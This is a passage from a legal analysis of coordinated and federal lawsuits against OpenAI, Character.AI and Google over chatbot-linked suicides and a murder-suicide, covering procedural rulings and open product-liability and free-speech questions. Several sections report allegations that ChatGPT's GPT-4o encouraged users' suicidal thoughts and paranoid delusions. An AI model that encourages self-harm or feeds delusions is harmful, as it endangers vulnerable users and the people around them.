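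The order carries even less weight on product liability in California, where most of the suits against OpenAI are, because that state has its own tests and precedents. The order's First Amendment reasoning transfers more easily, since the same amendment applies in every state. A California judge could adopt Conway's doubts about whether an LLM's words are speech, or could reject them after reading Eric Goldman's criticisms.

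The order can still be influential, and the settlement doesn't stop anyone from citing it. Lawyers cite trial rulings when they have no stronger authority, and Conway relied on an unpublished decision about Lyft's app. For the parents, the order may be most useful for showing that a judge read the companies' best arguments for ending a case at the start and let the case continue.

### OpenAI's answer in Raine and the coordination order

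Unlike Character Technologies, OpenAI began by filing an answer to the Raines' complaint, in November 2025 (Kang, 2025, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Can't Be Blamed For Teen's Suicide*). An answer doesn't ask the judge to rule on the defences in it, so this one didn't lead to a ruling like the Garcia order. OpenAI could still raise its legal objections later in a motion for judgment on the pleadings, which California judges decide by much the same test as a demurrer.

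On 14 November 2025, lawyers for seven other plaintiffs suing OpenAI asked California's Judicial Council, which oversees the state's courts, to coordinate their cases with *Raine*. Four of the seven suits concern deaths, including Amaurie Lacey's. In the other three, Hannah Madden, Allan Brooks and Jacob Irwin are suing over harm to themselves.

The lawyers argued that all eight cases involved the same defendants, the same version of ChatGPT and probably the same defences. They also pointed out that appellate courts had decided very few cases about chatbots, so judges in different counties might issue conflicting rulings.

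OpenAI supported coordination. The Raines and First County Bank, which is suing over the killing of Suzanne Adams, opposed it. A judge deciding such a request has to consider how far each case has progressed, what questions the cases share, and the risk of inconsistent rulings. The Raines had the most obvious reason to fear delay because they had sued ten weeks before the seven other plaintiffs.

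Judge Stephen Murphy heard the request on 30 January 2026 and granted it. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) reported 13 cases, but San Francisco Superior Court's written order of 3 February, *Order Re* (2026), lists 12. The missing case may be *Knowlton v. OpenAI*. The lawyers had listed it in a spreadsheet they emailed to the court, but Murphy left it out because he had no evidence that they had given proper notice of it. He said they could raise it with the trial judge.

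In a coordinated proceeding, one judge manages all the cases, decides the legal questions they share and can choose which to try first. Each family keeps its own claims and evidence, and a jury could find for one family and against another. Kaley G.M.'s social media case reached a jury through a California proceeding of this kind.

Murphy found that the cases were complex and suitable for coordination, and he recommended San Francisco as the place to hear them. Tech Justice Law's *Case Update* called this a significant procedural development. The order was only procedural, and Murphy didn't decide that ChatGPT is a product, even though the order is titled *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*. The lawyers had originally proposed calling the proceeding the ChatGPT Psychological Harm Litigation.

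The order also paused most activity until a trial judge took over. In the meantime, nobody could file a motion about evidence or take a challenge to a complaint any further, though the two sides still had to discuss in good faith any inadequate responses to existing requests for evidence. Murphy cancelled a 19 February hearing on OpenAI's own motion for a stay because his order had made the motion unnecessary. The Raines therefore lost on both coordination and delay, at least for the time being.

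Murphy also named the First Appellate District of the California Court of Appeal as the reviewing court. This may be the most important line in the order, because a published decision by that court, unlike a ruling by Conway, would bind every trial judge in California unless another appeal court disagreed. OpenAI could get such a decision before a verdict. A defendant who loses a demurrer can ask the appeal court to step in early, though the court usually refuses.

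### The coordinated proceeding by December 2026

The proceeding has grown quickly. On 1 December, the San Francisco Focal, a small local news site, reported in *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) that there were 33 coordinated suits and that Ethan Schulman was the judge. Four suits filed on 14 October, including *Habib*, had been likely to join the proceeding. Bernard and Hendrix reported that Tech Justice Law and its co-counsel had already brought a dozen cases against OpenAI in California's state courts, many of them now in the proceeding.

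It is unconfirmed whether Schulman has ruled on a demurrer or set a trial date. The San Francisco Focal still described whether ChatGPT is a product or a service as a central legal question, and reported OpenAI's argument that it is a service. That suggests Schulman had not finally settled the question, but he could have made a preliminary ruling, since a judge who lets a claim past a demurrer often leaves the final answer for later.

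If the judge rules on a demurrer, he can decide some questions for all the cases at once. Whether strict liability can apply to ChatGPT is mostly a question of law, and the answer would be the same for Adam Raine as for a 48-year-old. Causation differs in every case, so each family would still have to prove it separately.

The later suits may also have less in common with the first ones. The original petition concerned a single version of ChatGPT, and Tech Justice Law describes the coordinated claims as being about GPT-4o. But according to The San Francisco Focal's summary, the Habib family's complaint says that Mathias began expressing suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT in late March 2026. He died on 22 April, almost two years after OpenAI launched GPT-4o. He may have been using a later model with different rules and safeguards. If so, evidence about the hurried launch in May 2024 would do little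 to help his parents' case, but they could use the earlier suits to argue that OpenAI had ample warning by 2026.

Other courts could reach some of the same issues first. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and the eight state attorneys general sued in their own states' courts in October, so nine state courts now have similar claims before them. But because these suits mainly concern what OpenAI said about safety, a judge could decide them without ruling on whether ChatGPT is a product.

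### Lyons and the federal courts

Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in Connecticut on 5 August 2025. Each estate sued OpenAI, alleging that GPT-4o had encouraged Soelberg's paranoid delusions over hundreds of hours of conversation. First County Bank filed the suit for Adams's estate in San Francisco Superior Court, and that suit became one of the 12 coordinated cases. Emily Lyons, who administers Soelberg's estate, filed its suit in federal court on 29 December 2025.

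OpenAI asked the federal judge to dismiss or pause Lyons's suit. Kang (2026) reported in *OpenAI Wants 'Parallel' ChatGPT Murder-Suicide Suit Tossed* that the company argued the suit largely mirrored the bank's case. OpenAI relied on the *Colorado River* doctrine, named after a 1976 Supreme Court decision, which lets a federal court defer to a similar state case in exceptional circumstances.

On 13 April 2026, Judge Richard Seeborg refused to halt the federal wrongful death suit over OpenAI's chatbot. According to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026), he found "substantial doubt" that the state case would resolve the whole federal case. He also wrote that the defendants "repeatedly misstate the law" by suggesting that federal courts must defer, when the doctrine only permits them to. He did not see duplicate proceedings as a reason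 to halt the suit, because they are common.

In a five-page ruling, Seeborg compared the two suits and decided that both could go ahead. He didn't consider whether ChatGPT is a product, whether its replies are speech or whether Lyons had stated a valid claim, and OpenAI can still raise all of these points. The headline of Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT* could give the mistaken impression that the claims had passed some test.

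Part of his reasoning may still be useful in the children's cases. Courthouse News quotes him as saying that whether the model encouraged delusions that led to Adams's death is "not necessarily coextensive" with whether it encouraged her son's suicide. He added that a failure-to-warn claim depends on what a company knew or should have known about the particular risk, and that OpenAI's knowledge of the two risks may have differed. OpenAI could make the same argument against parents who rely on general evidence that users became too attached to chatbots. The Raines could cite OpenAI's rules on self-harm as evidence that it knew of the specific risk. Garcia's evidence of such knowledge was less direct.

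The ruling also means that state and federal courts may both interpret the same California law in cases about the same model. If Seeborg ruled first that ChatGPT was a product, Schulman could draw on his reasoning but would not have to follow it. Federal judges, however, normally follow published California Court of Appeal decisions on state law unless they have good reason to think the state's supreme court would disagree.

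### Gavalas and the remaining Character.AI claims

Joel Gavalas's suit over Gemini is in the same federal district as *Lyons* and raises the contested questions more directly. Google has asked the court to dismiss it, arguing in part that a chatbot's output is not a suitable subject for product liability claims. The plaintiffs have answered that the output isn't speech. It is unconfirmed whether the judge has ruled. A ruling would be another trial court's view, but it would come from outside Florida and concern a chatbot that Google made and ran itself.

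The January settlements covered particular families, and other claims against Character Technologies may follow. In their petition to coordinate the OpenAI cases, which San Francisco Superior Court granted, Garcia's lawyers said they represented several more families who had not yet sued Character.AI. Kentucky's attorney general also sued the company in January 2026, and private settlements with parents don't affect the state's claims.

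Disputes that go to arbitration may never produce a public ruling. A private decision-maker replaces the judge and jury, usually in confidence and with very limited rights of appeal. At the Senate hearing where Garcia testified in September 2025, a Texas mother who appeared as Jane Doe said that Character.AI had forced her family into arbitration, arguing that her son was bound by terms he had accepted at 15. She said the company then refused to take part. It is unconfirmed whether any family's claim against Character.AI is now in arbitration.

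If companies can routinely send these cases to arbitrators, the law on chatbots will develop slowly, because an arbitrator's decision sets no precedent. Families may be able to avoid arbitration by raising the same objections to an arbitration clause that the Raines can raise to OpenAI's terms of use. A company can respond that the arbitrator should decide whether a child has cancelled the contract.

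### The Florida State University suit

OpenAI also faces a suit in a Florida federal court from the widow of a man killed in the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. No child died, and the gunman was an adult, but the case matters to the parents because OpenAI's motion to dismiss put the speech question before another federal judge in Florida, where Conway sits.

Law360 reported that OpenAI filed the motion in September 2026, disputing that it had a duty to warn, and that the widow replied in October that the First Amendment doesn't shield the company's conduct. It is unconfirmed whether the judge has ruled on the motion.

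The reason for any ruling would matter more to the parents than the result. If the judge dismissed the suit because OpenAI owed no duty to strangers, the decision would barely affect the Raines' case, since Adam used ChatGPT himself. But if the judge held that the First Amendment barred the suit because ChatGPT's replies were protected speech, OpenAI would cite the decision against every family in the coordinated proceeding.

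The widow could appeal a dismissal immediately, because it would normally be a final judgment. The Eleventh Circuit would then face the speech question it never heard in *Garcia*, though on facts much less sympathetic to the user. If OpenAI lost the motion, it would need the same permission for an early appeal that Conway refused Character Technologies.
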